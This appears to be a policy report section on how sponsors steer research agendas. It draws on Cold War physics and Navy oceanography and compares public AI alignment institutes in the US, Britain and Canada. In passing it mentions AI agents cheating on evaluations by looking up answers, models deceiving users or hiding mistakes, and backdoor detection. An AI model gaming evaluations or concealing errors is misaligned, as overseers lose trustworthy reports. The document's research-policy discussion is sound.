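Work on some alignment questions continued under other headings. Late in 2025 CAISI published work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, for instance by looking up answers to tasks they are supposed to solve. It also co-sponsors AI Forge, whose first list of requests included tests for deception. The old institute hadn't published much alignment research, so the change of name can't have displaced much. The clearer losses were in fairness and the other subjects that the new government had rejected by name.

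The comparison can't isolate the effect of politics. AI agents became far more capable over the same period, so both institutes would probably have studied them more under any government. Bias was already a smaller part of the British institute's work, which made it easier to drop. But in both countries ministers changed the agenda within a year of taking office, without having to show that the earlier questions had been answered.

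## Whether mission money redirects whole fields

A minister can change what one institute studies within a year, but changing what a whole field studies is harder because researchers who dislike a sponsor's questions can look for money elsewhere. American physicists had very little other funding to turn to after the Second World War, so historians have used their field to study how far a sponsor can steer a science.

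### The argument over postwar physics

The historian Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* compiled extensive statistics on American physics. As Kaiser summarizes it, the budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before World War II. Defense agencies provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between.

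Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex, as a defense agency. This choice greatly affects the percentages, because the commission also paid for most of the large particle accelerators, which physicists mainly wanted for studying matter.

Suppose physicists had $1 million for basic research before the war. A 25-fold increase would give them $25 million, and if 98% of that came from defense agencies, other sources would provide $500,000. On these figures, most of the defense money was new to physics, not diverted from civilian grants. But a physicist who wanted to avoid military funding would have had about half as much to apply for as before the war, in a much larger profession.

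Forman concluded that physicists had kept only "the illusion of autonomy". They chose their own experiments and considered their work fundamental, but the military's needs determined which kinds of physics grew. According to Jouvenet's summary in *L’océan sous surveillance* (2022), Forman thought that technical feats and gadgets had replaced the search for the laws of nature. If he was right, this was agenda capture across a whole science.

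The historian Daniel Kevles gave a much more favorable account in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), arguing that physics flourished under defense funding. Both particle physics and fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics, grew, so the discipline became more diverse. He also thought that most physicists were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began.

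Kevles also had a more basic objection, which was that physics had no natural course for the military to divert it from. Physicists have always depended on patrons, whether universities, industry or foundations, and those patrons had their own interests.

Kevles is probably right that physics has no natural course, but Forman's argument only requires a comparison with some other way of funding physics. If Congress had given the same money to the National Science Foundation, physicists might have studied a different mix of questions. However, Congress might never have approved so much money for physics without a Soviet threat, so the realistic alternative may have been a much smaller field. Military money could easily have widened physics compared with that smaller field while narrowing it compared with a civilian-funded field with the same budget.

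The physicists' contentment doesn't settle whether military funding redirected physics, because people who disliked military work could leave the field or never enter it, and those who stayed learned which problems got funded.

### Evidence that could decide between them

One useful kind of evidence is who thought of a project first. The historian Zuoyue Wang describes one case in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995). In April 1957, physicists at Stanford asked three federal agencies for a two-mile-long electron accelerator that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Their proposal justified the machine almost entirely by its value to high-energy physics. They seem to have assumed the government would pay, since by 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was already planning to fund about one large accelerator a year.

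This supports Kevles, because the physicists chose the question and the machine. They privately preferred the Office of Naval Research, which tended to give universities more freedom. Scientists complained of the civilian commission's red tape and micromanagement. Whether funding was military is therefore a poor guide to how closely the sponsor supervised the work.

But the agencies had their own reasons to pay. The commission told Congress that its accelerators would help the country stay ahead of the Soviet Union. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower's science advisers backed the Stanford machine partly for national prestige, and in 1959 Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million to build it. The Cold War helps explain why the physicists could get that much money, though not what they wanted to study. Scientists in a field without Soviet competition would presumably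 have had a harder time getting it.

The evidence from the laser is more mixed. By 1962 nearly every Army, Navy and Air Force research agency was supporting laser work or talking about it. In the Physics Today article *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, Seidel (1988) argues that rivalry between the services and a "cash and crash" approach moved the work too early from exploration to building bigger devices. But Seidel also credits the military with a significant share of all laser research at a time when most commercial uses were too risky for companies to fund.

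Military sponsors gave some questions little attention, but they also helped create a new field. Physics Today's *Cold war science* describes a 2015 argument by the historian Benjamin Wilson that nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light interacts with materials, grew out of the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders moved between secret work for contractors such as RAND and open research at universities.

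Historians have also looked at whether sponsors got the answers they wanted. In *Introduction*, an overview of newer research on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) conclude that the source and scale of the money didn't determine the results. Researchers on one military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and found the Soviet system more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Game theory, which analysts developed to study war, later became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology.

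These cases are good evidence that scientists could reach unwelcome conclusions and that other people could reuse their methods, but weaker evidence that scientists could choose their questions. The military chose the Soviet Union as the subject of the interviews, and a study of farming in India, for example, would have needed a different sponsor.

Another weakness of most of this history is that historians who trace funding mostly study the fields that received it. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Audra Wolfe accepts that the military's influence was pervasive and often harmful, but points out that these histories leave out large areas of science that the military cared little about. Without studying those areas, it is hard to tell whether defense-funded fields grew at their expense or alongside them.

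According to *Science policy and the Cold War*, historian Stuart Leslie argued in his 1993 book on MIT and Stanford that military technologies defined the critical problems for a generation of American scientists and engineers. Both universities were among the biggest winners of defense contracts, so the effect was likely to be strongest there, which limits how far the book's findings apply to other universities.

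A better test would compare the same specialty across countries where the military funded different shares of it. Kaiser did this for physics textbooks and found that enrollment mattered more than patronage. He calls Forman's account "dollar determinism" because it links the budget directly to the ideas, without the classrooms, machines and departments in between. The comparison would be harder for research topics, since American physicists influenced what physicists in other countries studied.

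### Navy money and the ocean

Oceanography is an even clearer case of a field with one main sponsor. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes examined the three leading American centers, Scripps, Woods Hole and Lamont. Norwegian, British and German oceanographers led the field before the Second World War, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. American oceanographers had little money and worked mostly in shallow coastal water. Then the Navy needed to find submarines, and for several decades the Office of Naval Research was practically the field's only patron.

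Submarines are easiest to find by sound, and how sound travels through the sea depends on the water's temperature, salinity and pressure. The Navy therefore paid for expeditions to measure all three repeatedly, because conditions changed with the time of day and the season. This drew attention to the thermocline, the layer in which water gets colder quickly with depth. In *Science on a Mission*, their review of Oreskes's book, Watkins and Ohnesorge explain that the Navy's practical problem helped lead to an important model of how deep water circulates globally. Oreskes thinks almost everyone else had ignored that aspect of the ocean.

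The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small submarine meant for rescue and salvage that could carry people to the deep seabed. In 1966 it helped recover a hydrogen bomb from the Mediterranean. Oceanographers couldn't use Alvin for their own research during its first three years and showed little interest in doing so. In the 1970s they took it to the ridges where the sea floor spreads apart, and they later made one of the greatest discoveries in the history of the field when they found hot springs surrounded by animals that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

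Other questions had to wait. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using the submersible Alvin to study giant squid, but the Navy turned him down, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Forty years later a Japanese team reported the first observation of a live giant squid in its natural habitat.

In a much more serious example, Oreskes found that American oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Some wanted to, but their proposals failed because the Navy's agenda took priority. Jouvenet reports that projects ended when they no longer seemed useful to the Navy, even if scientists insisted on their intellectual value.

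Secrecy also had mixed effects. Navy expeditions produced much of the sea-floor mapping data that helped establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. But the Navy classified detailed maps, so the geologists best able to interpret them often couldn't see them. Some oceanographers published deliberately blurred versions that showed only the overall pattern. Oreskes argues that the restrictions delayed the theory.

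The neglect of marine biology caused trouble decades later. When military funding fell at the end of the Cold War, oceanographers proposed sending loud pulses of sound across whole oceans. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so they could use the travel times to tell whether the oceans were warming. Marine biologists and members of the public worried that the noise would harm whales. The opposition surprised the oceanographers, and they had little evidence to answer it because their military sponsor had never had much reason to pay for such research, and even less to study whether its own sonar harmed marine life.

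Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Any funder with one deep-sea submarine has to reject most proposals, and a civilian agency might have rejected the giant squid proposal too. Some oceanographers who held Navy grants remember that the Navy found good scientists and left them alone. Jouvenet finds the book convincing but notes that it covers few institutions, and suggests that research on other countries would be a useful comparison. If oceanographers in countries where the navy gave them less money began studying climate change earlier, Oreskes's case would be much stronger.

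Watkins and Ohnesorge, drawing on Oreskes, point out that scientists' own accounts of their motives are hard to trust. Many people assume that scientists exaggerated the military value of their work to get grants, but Oreskes found that they also later described Navy projects as though scientific curiosity had been the motive all along. A survey asking AI Forge's winners whether they would have chosen the same topics without the funding would have the same problem.

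Americans probably learned much more about the ocean with Navy funding than they would have without it, including about some questions the Navy had no interest in. Oceanography was so small before the war that there was little marine biology to displace. The best argument that Navy funding narrowed the field concerns later decades, when oceanography was large and well equipped enough to take up climate change but mostly didn't.

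### What economists have measured

To make up for the missing comparison, economists have looked for cases where similar researchers or firms received different funding. Four of their studies are relevant to how a government program might affect AI safety, although none is about AI safety.

Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), asked how much money it takes to make scientists change topic. The US National Institutes of Health funds most biomedical research through open competitions but also issues calls on specific subjects. Myers used the text of scientists' earlier work to measure how close each was to a call's subject, then looked at how that closeness and the money on offer affected who applied. He found that even a small change of direction required substantial extra funding, but that targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, which might make up for the extra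 cost.

This suggests that a call for AI safety research will mostly attract people who already work on something similar. That limits the damage from a badly chosen call but also makes it harder to bring new people into the field. AI researchers may be easier to move than biologists, who often depend on particular animals, samples and equipment. A machine learning researcher can sometimes use the same computers and many of the same skills to switch from making a model more accurate to testing whether it deceives its users. Myers also studied established scientists, who have much more to give up by changing topics than doctoral students do.

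In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied whether government research money replaces companies' own spending (crowding out) or increases it (crowding in). They used data on industries across the wealthy OECD countries and on individual French firms. Comparing industries directly would be misleading, because governments may favor industries that are about to grow anyway. The economists therefore used changes in defense research budgets, which often follow wars and threats rather than an industry's prospects.

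The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more privately funded research in the same industry, an effect called crowding in. For example, if a government raised its spending from $100 million to $110 million in an industry where companies spent $400 million, the companies would add about $20 million. Research employment rose too, so the money didn't all go into higher salaries.

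DARPA's hope that companies will follow AI Forge's lead is therefore reasonable, but the estimate is an average over industries such as aerospace, where the government is often a major customer. It might not apply to AI companies that sell mostly to private users. The study also measured how much companies spent, not which questions they studied. Companies could respond to a program on AI assurance by spending more on certification but no more on alignment, which would still count as crowding in.

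In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied what happens when a military sponsor lets applicants choose the problem. The US Air Force traditionally asked for specific technologies when it offered research contracts to small businesses. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might use. The economists compared firms that scored just high enough to win with firms that just missed, since chance probably explains much of the difference between them.

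Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by about five percentage points and led to more patents and more military contracts outside the program. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these, but it made firms more likely to win further awards from the same program. The open competitions also attracted younger firms that hadn't worked with the military before.

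This is the most direct evidence that a defense agency can get more from researchers by specifying less. It suggests that a call for any work on making AI agents trustworthy would do better than one with a fixed list of challenges. But venture capital and contracts are poor measures of success for alignment research, where a proof that a popular safety method can't work might be extremely valuable and attract no investors. The applicants' freedom was also limited, because they still had to persuade the Air Force that their idea was useful to it.

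*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health fund defined projects, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another. The economists followed 73 Hughes investigators and a comparison group of winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the groups so that their earlier records were similar.

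The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than their earlier records would predict, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also explored more new topics and published more papers that hardly anybody cited. A funder should expect this pattern if scientists are taking bigger risks.

The institute picks people it believes are about to do outstanding work, so some of the difference may reflect good selection. It also combines long-term funding, freedom and generous budgets, and the study can't show which mattered most. Still, the result is a reason to worry about AI Forge's 12-month awards, which give a team good reason to avoid a question that might take three years and lead nowhere. Many alignment questions are like this, though others need only a few months of experiments.

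### How much of AI safety governments pay for

A sponsor that provides 98% of a field's money can redirect the field in ways that a minor sponsor can't. In AI, companies have most of the resources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Companies also hire most new computing PhDs and pay far more than government centers do.

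Nobody has published a full account of spending on AI safety, because companies don't report theirs separately and some government work is secret. But a few figures from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of what share is publicly funded.

| Funder | Basis for the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Ten awards at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Britain's Alignment Project | The fund's initial £15 million | About $20 million |
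| Open Philanthropy | Planned spending on its 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million |
| AI companies | 300 researchers at the pay Anthropic advertised in March 2026 | $105–150 million |

The ten awards and the 300 researchers are assumptions. On these numbers, the two government programs would provide $35 million of a total between $180 million and $225 million, or about 16–19%. The true share could be higher, because the table leaves out the staff of government institutes and any work by FFRDCs and UARCs. Doubling the public amount would raise the share to 27–33%. The true share could also be lower, because the table leaves out companies' computing costs and most philanthropic grants, and the Alignment Project's money includes contributions from companies and charities.

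Even the highest of these shares is far below what Forman found in physics, so a government program is unlikely to take over the AI safety agenda in the same way. A researcher who dislikes DARPA's challenges can apply to a charity or join a company. The history of physics and oceanography would be a better guide if those alternatives disappeared, for example because AI companies ran out of money or a major donor lost interest.

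The public share is larger among researchers who depend on grants. Excluding company funding, the two government programs would provide $35 million of the remaining $75 million, almost half. AI Forge could therefore strongly affect what American universities study while barely changing the work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. It could also have a large effect on a small subject. If only ten people in the world study how to verify that an AI agent has followed its instructions, a single $1.5 million award could pay for several more, or lead several of the ten to switch subjects.

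AI companies are probably the largest sponsors of AI safety research, and they have their own interests, so Forman's question applies to them at least as much as to the government. A company has good reason to study why its model gives harmful answers and less reason to study whether it should build the next model at all. Public money could pay for research on questions like the second, but AI Forge starts from the hypothesis that its research will speed up adoption.

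Funding figures also understate the government's influence. The NSA reportedly got AI companies to pause cryptography research that it hadn't paid for. It could do this because of its legal powers, secret knowledge and close relationships with the companies, which aren't recorded in grant data.

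## What the record implies for public alignment institutes

Governments can also influence AI safety research openly, by setting up an institute or a fund for it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed two institutes for the United States. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a much larger version of CAISI, which is also part of Commerce.

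Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does its own research and leads a grant fund called the Alignment Project. A separate British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a program called Safeguarded AI. Canada pays CIFAR, a research charity, to fund AI safety projects.

| Design | Sponsor and money | Who chooses the questions | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
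| National AI Laboratory | Commerce Department; a few tens of millions of dollars a year for a prototype, more at full size | Commerce and NIST, through contracts | Staff could publish, but FAS sets no detailed terms | Proposal |
| Enlarged CAISI | Commerce Department; $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million for setup | The center's leaders, within a mandate on large-scale risks | FAS sets no rule | Proposal |
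| Alignment Project | AISI with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders; £27 million | Researchers, within AISI's priorities | Case by case | 60 projects; closed to new applications in August 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA; £59 million | The program director | Tools open by default; applications can be proprietary | Runs to the end of 2027 |
| Canada's program | Canadian government; C$27 million | CIFAR, with advice from a research council | No rule in CIFAR's first-year summary | 12 projects in 2025 |

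### The two American proposals

The congressional ban on new FFRDCs covers only the Defense Department, so it wouldn't stop Commerce from founding one. Commerce would have to show that no existing source could meet its need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, and send its plan to a White House office for review. FAS notes that recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

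Much of the case for the laboratory is about hiring. According to FAS, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers can earn five times the cap or more. An FFRDC could narrow that gap. FAS also expects it to attract people who want more freedom to publish than companies allow, since some senior researchers already take large pay cuts to move to universities.

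The laboratory would start work when an agency requested it, and its contracts with Commerce and NIST would determine its priorities, although its researchers could suggest topics. FAS quotes a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. That's sensible advice about managing scientists, but the sponsor would still choose the questions.

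The enlarged CAISI would stay inside the government. In mid-2025 the center's budget was about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, according to FAS. The proposal would give it 80 to 150 technical staff, who would test models for deception and power-seeking as well as for dangerous knowledge. Between 40% and 60% of all staff would do technical research, including alignment and interpretability. As proposed, the center is closer to an alignment institute than the National AI Laboratory is. But it would also give the president emergency warnings about AI, and its researchers would probably have to interrupt their work whenever a worrying model appeared.

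### Britain's Alignment Project

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who get priority access to leading models. Their agenda changed when a new government renamed the institute, but the Alignment Project lets researchers elsewhere propose their own work. AISI said in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so it was at least trying to broaden what the field studies.

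Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications for the first round of funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners received about £450,000 on average. They include economists at Yale and MIT who will apply incentive theory to controlling AI systems, and a Stanford team testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that judges how reliable information is and has little tendency to act on its own. These projects would be hard to fit into a defense task order because no office has requested the results.

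The fund gives researchers less time than its subject might suggest. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommended four to six months for projects it pays for directly, compared with AI Forge's 12 months. Other funders' projects can run for up to two years. The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, which suits a series of planned experiments better than a theoretical problem that might yield nothing for a year.

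AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. According to its *Grants* page, applicants should propose research that wouldn't happen without the money. This is the right test of whether a fund gets new questions studied or just relabels existing work, but every applicant has a reason to say their project passes it.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

ARIA published its plans for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. It wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check what the AI proposed to do. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a check.

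ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning this required, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, the program director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that they would probably choose none of the teams. General-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive agreed, as Dalrymple recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

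The £18 million went to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical proofs about software and machines. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, and her program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building critical software with machine-checked proofs while another team attacks it. This continues DARPA's work on the unmanned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that DARPA program, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple announced the change.

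Verified software is valuable and would make a misbehaving AI system easier to contain. But the program has moved from controlling powerful AI toward assuring what AI produces. Ammann acknowledges that her plan still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, so alignment is now partly an assumption of the program. Neither Dalrymple's nor Ammann's account mentions any pressure from a security agency on ARIA to make this change.

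### Canada's two programs

Canada split its AI safety research into two programs when it founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. The National Research Council of Canada runs a government-directed program on priorities such as cybersecurity and national security, and CIFAR steers the other program (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

In 2025 CIFAR's program spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists subjects ranging from the loss of human control over AI to discrimination and disinformation. The British and American institutes dropped work on bias after changes of government, so Canada's program covers questions that its larger counterparts have given up. But its projects average C$200,000 each, so it can't do much research that requires expensive computing.

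In June 2026 the federal government promised the institute C$50 million in a new AI strategy, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would expand its ability to evaluate AI models transparently.

### One sponsor or several

Having several sponsors mainly helps an institute survive. ARPA kept computer security projects going when Air Force funding collapsed in 1976, and the nuclear weapons agency rescued JASON in 2019. The evidence for this is fairly good, although it consists of individual cases.

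Several sponsors might also support a wider range of questions, but this depends on how they make decisions. Suppose each of three funders has an independent 20% chance of liking an unusual proposal. The proposal has about a 49% chance of being funded if any one of them can pay for it alone, but less than a 1% chance if all three must agree. The Alignment Project could resemble either case. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, but a selection board makes the final decisions.

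Additional sponsors also bring their own interests. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also members. Companies have little reason to fund research on whether they should stop building their models, so the sponsors would have to reserve some government or charitable money for it.

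A joint fund can also help smaller countries. CIFAR has committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, each receiving up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canada could support its own researchers this way without running another competition.

### How much research the staff should choose

Neither FAS proposal reserves a fixed share of the budget for discretionary research. A hypothetical institute with $100 million a year and projects that each cost $1.5 million a year can illustrate the difference a fixed share would make.

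| | 5% discretionary | 30% discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Money for projects staff propose | $5 million | $30 million |
| Projects staff propose | 3 | 20 |
| Money the sponsor directs | $95 million | $70 million |
| Projects the sponsor directs | 63 | 46 |

With the larger share, the sponsor gives up $25 million a year, enough for about 17 of its own projects. The loss could be serious if those projects include tests that officials need before deploying a model, but it is small if they are the sponsor's least useful studies.

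Running more staff projects gives the institute many more chances to find something nobody asked for. If each project independently has a 10% chance of an important result, three projects have a 27% chance of producing at least one, while 20 have an 88% chance. That chance would be much lower if the 20 teams shared the same mistaken theory of how AI agents form goals.

A larger share also makes long projects easier to support. If each project lasts three years, an institute that can fund three at a time can start only about one a year. A researcher who has a good idea just after the money runs out might have to wait a year, or leave. An institute that can fund 20 at a time could start six or seven a year.

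There is decent evidence that freedom helps scientists, but nobody has shown that 30% is better than 5%. The study of Howard Hughes biologists couldn't separate the effect of freedom from that of generous, long-term funding, and the US energy laboratories provide no evidence about a 30% share because the law limits them to 6%. Smaller projects are another option. At the energy laboratories' average of about $380,000, the 5% share would pay for 13 projects, enough to explore new ideas but not to run many large experiments.

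### Who picks the projects

A panel of outside scientists can protect researchers from a sponsor's narrow idea of what is useful. It can also slow decisions and favor work that resembles its members' own.

AISI assigns one of its researchers to help each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal. These advisers can't sit on the final assessment panel, because they might favor projects they had worked on. But under AISI's rules, they also review the initial applications. AISI reduced more than 800 applications to 101 at that stage, and 60 of those won funding. AISI therefore rejected about seven out of eight applications before the independent panel could see them. An institute that wanted independent selection would need outsiders in the first round, when reviewers reject most of the unusual ideas.

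CIFAR says that a council including researchers from Canada's three national AI institutes advises the country's program. The council's expertise is useful, but two of those institutes, Mila and Vector, also ran projects that the program funded in 2025, so the council needs strict rules on conflicts of interest. The program also drew on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, for its first topics, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. A review written for many governments is less likely to reflect one agency's needs, though it will probably favor questions that experts already recognize.

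ARIA relies heavily on one program director. This lets it back an idea that a committee would find too strange, and change course in a few days. It also means researchers can lose an opportunity when one person changes his mind. Evidence about which system chooses better research is weak, because none of these programs has tested different kinds of panel on the same applications.

### Publication and foreign researchers

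Publishing by default lets other people build on research and find its flaws. Of the six choices, it has the best supporting evidence, which comes from the wartime patent orders and the debate over the Orange Book. ARIA releases the tools it funds as open source or under a permissive license, but software for particular uses can stay proprietary. The Alignment Project decides case by case, and companies backed by its venture capital partners may face extra limits. A researcher who must ask permission after finishing a project has little protection. It would be safer to agree on any exceptions before the work starts, as US policy on fundamental research does with classification.

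Open research carries risks even when it reveals no dangerous secrets. ARIA expects AI companies to use its open tools to make their models better at formal reasoning. That should lead to safer software, but it could also speed up the development of more powerful models before anyone knows how to align them.

A simple argument for admitting foreign researchers is that they earn most of the AI doctorates in the United States. The Alignment Project has no nationality restriction, and its first grants went to projects in eight countries. Doctoral students usually can't lead projects because the rules require an employment contract, but that requirement applies to British students too.

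The main drawback of employing many foreign staff is that a center can't easily work with classified data. FAS accepts that much of the National AI Laboratory's security work wouldn't need classified data, so the laboratory could require clearances only for posts that involve it. There is strong evidence that citizenship rules shrink the pool of researchers, but little evidence about how they affect the questions a center studies. A center that hires only citizens might still have a broad agenda.

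### Protection from sudden termination

Long-term support lets researchers work on questions that might take years, and gives students a reason to specialize in them. But it can also keep money in a project after outside developments have made it unnecessary. ARIA's canceled strand, for example, would have paid a team to build abilities that other companies' models were about to have anyway.

ARIA handled part of this well. It canceled a competition but left existing contracts for its tools unchanged, according to its announcement of the new program director. Other institutes could also guarantee the grants they have awarded while staying free to change future calls. But teams had already spent months preparing proposals, and ARIA could have spared them some of that work by reviewing the strand before asking them to start.

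The Alignment Project shows how uncertain future calls can be. In February 2026, AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The first 60 projects kept their funding, but anyone planning to hire a postdoctoral researcher with a second-round grant would have had to find other money. Existing grants aren't completely secure either, because the funding agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

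FAS proposes that Congress authorize the enlarged CAISI for five years, with a GAO review after three years and a separate National Academies study of the center's scientific quality. These reviews would make it harder to close the center arbitrarily. They wouldn't protect particular research questions, because a new administration could keep the center but change what it studies, as happened at the renamed institutes. To protect alignment research, Congress would have to name it in the law or reserve money for it.

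The cases of JASON and the software vulnerability program are strong evidence that support can end suddenly. The evidence on how long support should be guaranteed is weaker. Five years seems reasonable for a group of researchers, since it covers a typical doctorate, but is probably too long for a fixed list of technical challenges.

### Should an FFRDC assess frontier models?

FAS wants the National AI Laboratory to evaluate leading models regularly, check foreign ones for security problems, and respond quickly when a new danger appears. An FFRDC's independence from industry, access to confidential data, and long-serving staff would help with this work.

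The laboratory wouldn't have to train giant models. FAS estimates that experiments on existing models would need millions of dollars of computing a year, much less than training a giant one would. But some tests require a copy of the model, which a hostile government might try to steal. FAS's other memo therefore recommends a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its models in 2024. Without such a facility, assessors would have to do much of their work on a company's own systems and would depend on the access the company gave them.

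The bigger difficulty is that the sponsor, the Commerce Department, also promotes American AI exports, and FAS wants the laboratory to help with that as well as test models. If the laboratory found that a leading American model often hid its mistakes from users, the finding would be important for safety but awkward for officials trying to sell the model abroad. Conflict-of-interest rules would prevent the contractor from owning shares in the company, but they don't cover the department's interest in the company's success. Commerce could reduce the problem by promising in the sponsoring agreement to publish the results, with secret details removed, or the government could assign the assessments to an agency that doesn't promote exports.

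Assessment could also displace research inside the laboratory. If the laboratory has 60 researchers and each new model takes ten of them two months to test, 12 important releases a year would use 240 of its 720 researcher-months, or a third. Managers would be tempted to take those months from projects without deadlines. A separate testing staff would help. So would handing tests to ordinary companies once they become routine, since FFRDCs are supposed to do work that nobody else can do as well, and routine testing probably doesn't qualify.

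### Mission-led or investigator-led research

The argument for a mission-led institute is that useful safety work often depends on access to government agencies. Anthropic couldn't have checked its classifier for nuclear conversations as well without the weapons agency's expertise. A researcher who knows how an agency uses AI agents can study failures that someone at a university wouldn't think of. Results are also more likely to affect decisions if officials asked for them. FAS makes many of these points in its case for the National AI Laboratory, though it also wants the laboratory to do basic research.

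People who prefer investigator-led work outside any security agency can reply that alignment researchers don't yet agree on the right questions, so a sponsor is poorly placed to specify them. They can cite the Air Force's open competitions and the questions the Navy neglected in oceanography. A security agency also has reasons to restrict publication and foreign staff. And if the office that wants to deploy a system pays researchers' salaries, they may be reluctant to ask whether the government should deploy it at all.

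Both sides have a point, and much depends on what is holding the research back. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge, whereas working out why training gives models unintended goals mostly requires good ideas, computing power and access to a model's internals, which a security agency has no special ability to provide. But independence doesn't guarantee a broad agenda either. Academic researchers follow fashions too, and AISI designed the Alignment Project partly to correct the field's blind spots.

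In *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends a different approach for each kind of problem. For science that uses AI, it wants the government to give independent institutes flexible grants of $10 million to $50 million a year. One type of grant would back a group of people instead of a project. For interpretability, it suggests that defense and intelligence agencies describe the features they need, then offer prizes for tools that have them or promise to buy those tools.

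Prizes would leave researchers free to try different methods, which is sensible while nobody knows which will work. But the agencies would still define success, as the Orange Book did, and a tool that detects hidden backdoors could win without revealing whether a model is honest. The independent institutes would suit alignment research better, although the Institute for Progress didn't design them for it. Their pilot would take about 1% of existing science budgets, so funding new questions in AI safety might mean dropping some in biology or physics.

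Canada has already tried to combine the two approaches by running separate programs for the government's priorities and for CIFAR's researchers. This protects the researchers' agenda better than asking one center to balance both, but only as long as both programs get money. McLauchlan's report on the new C$50 million gives no breakdown between them. If most of it goes to government evaluations, Canada could have a mainly mission-led institute without anyone deciding to cut CIFAR's program.
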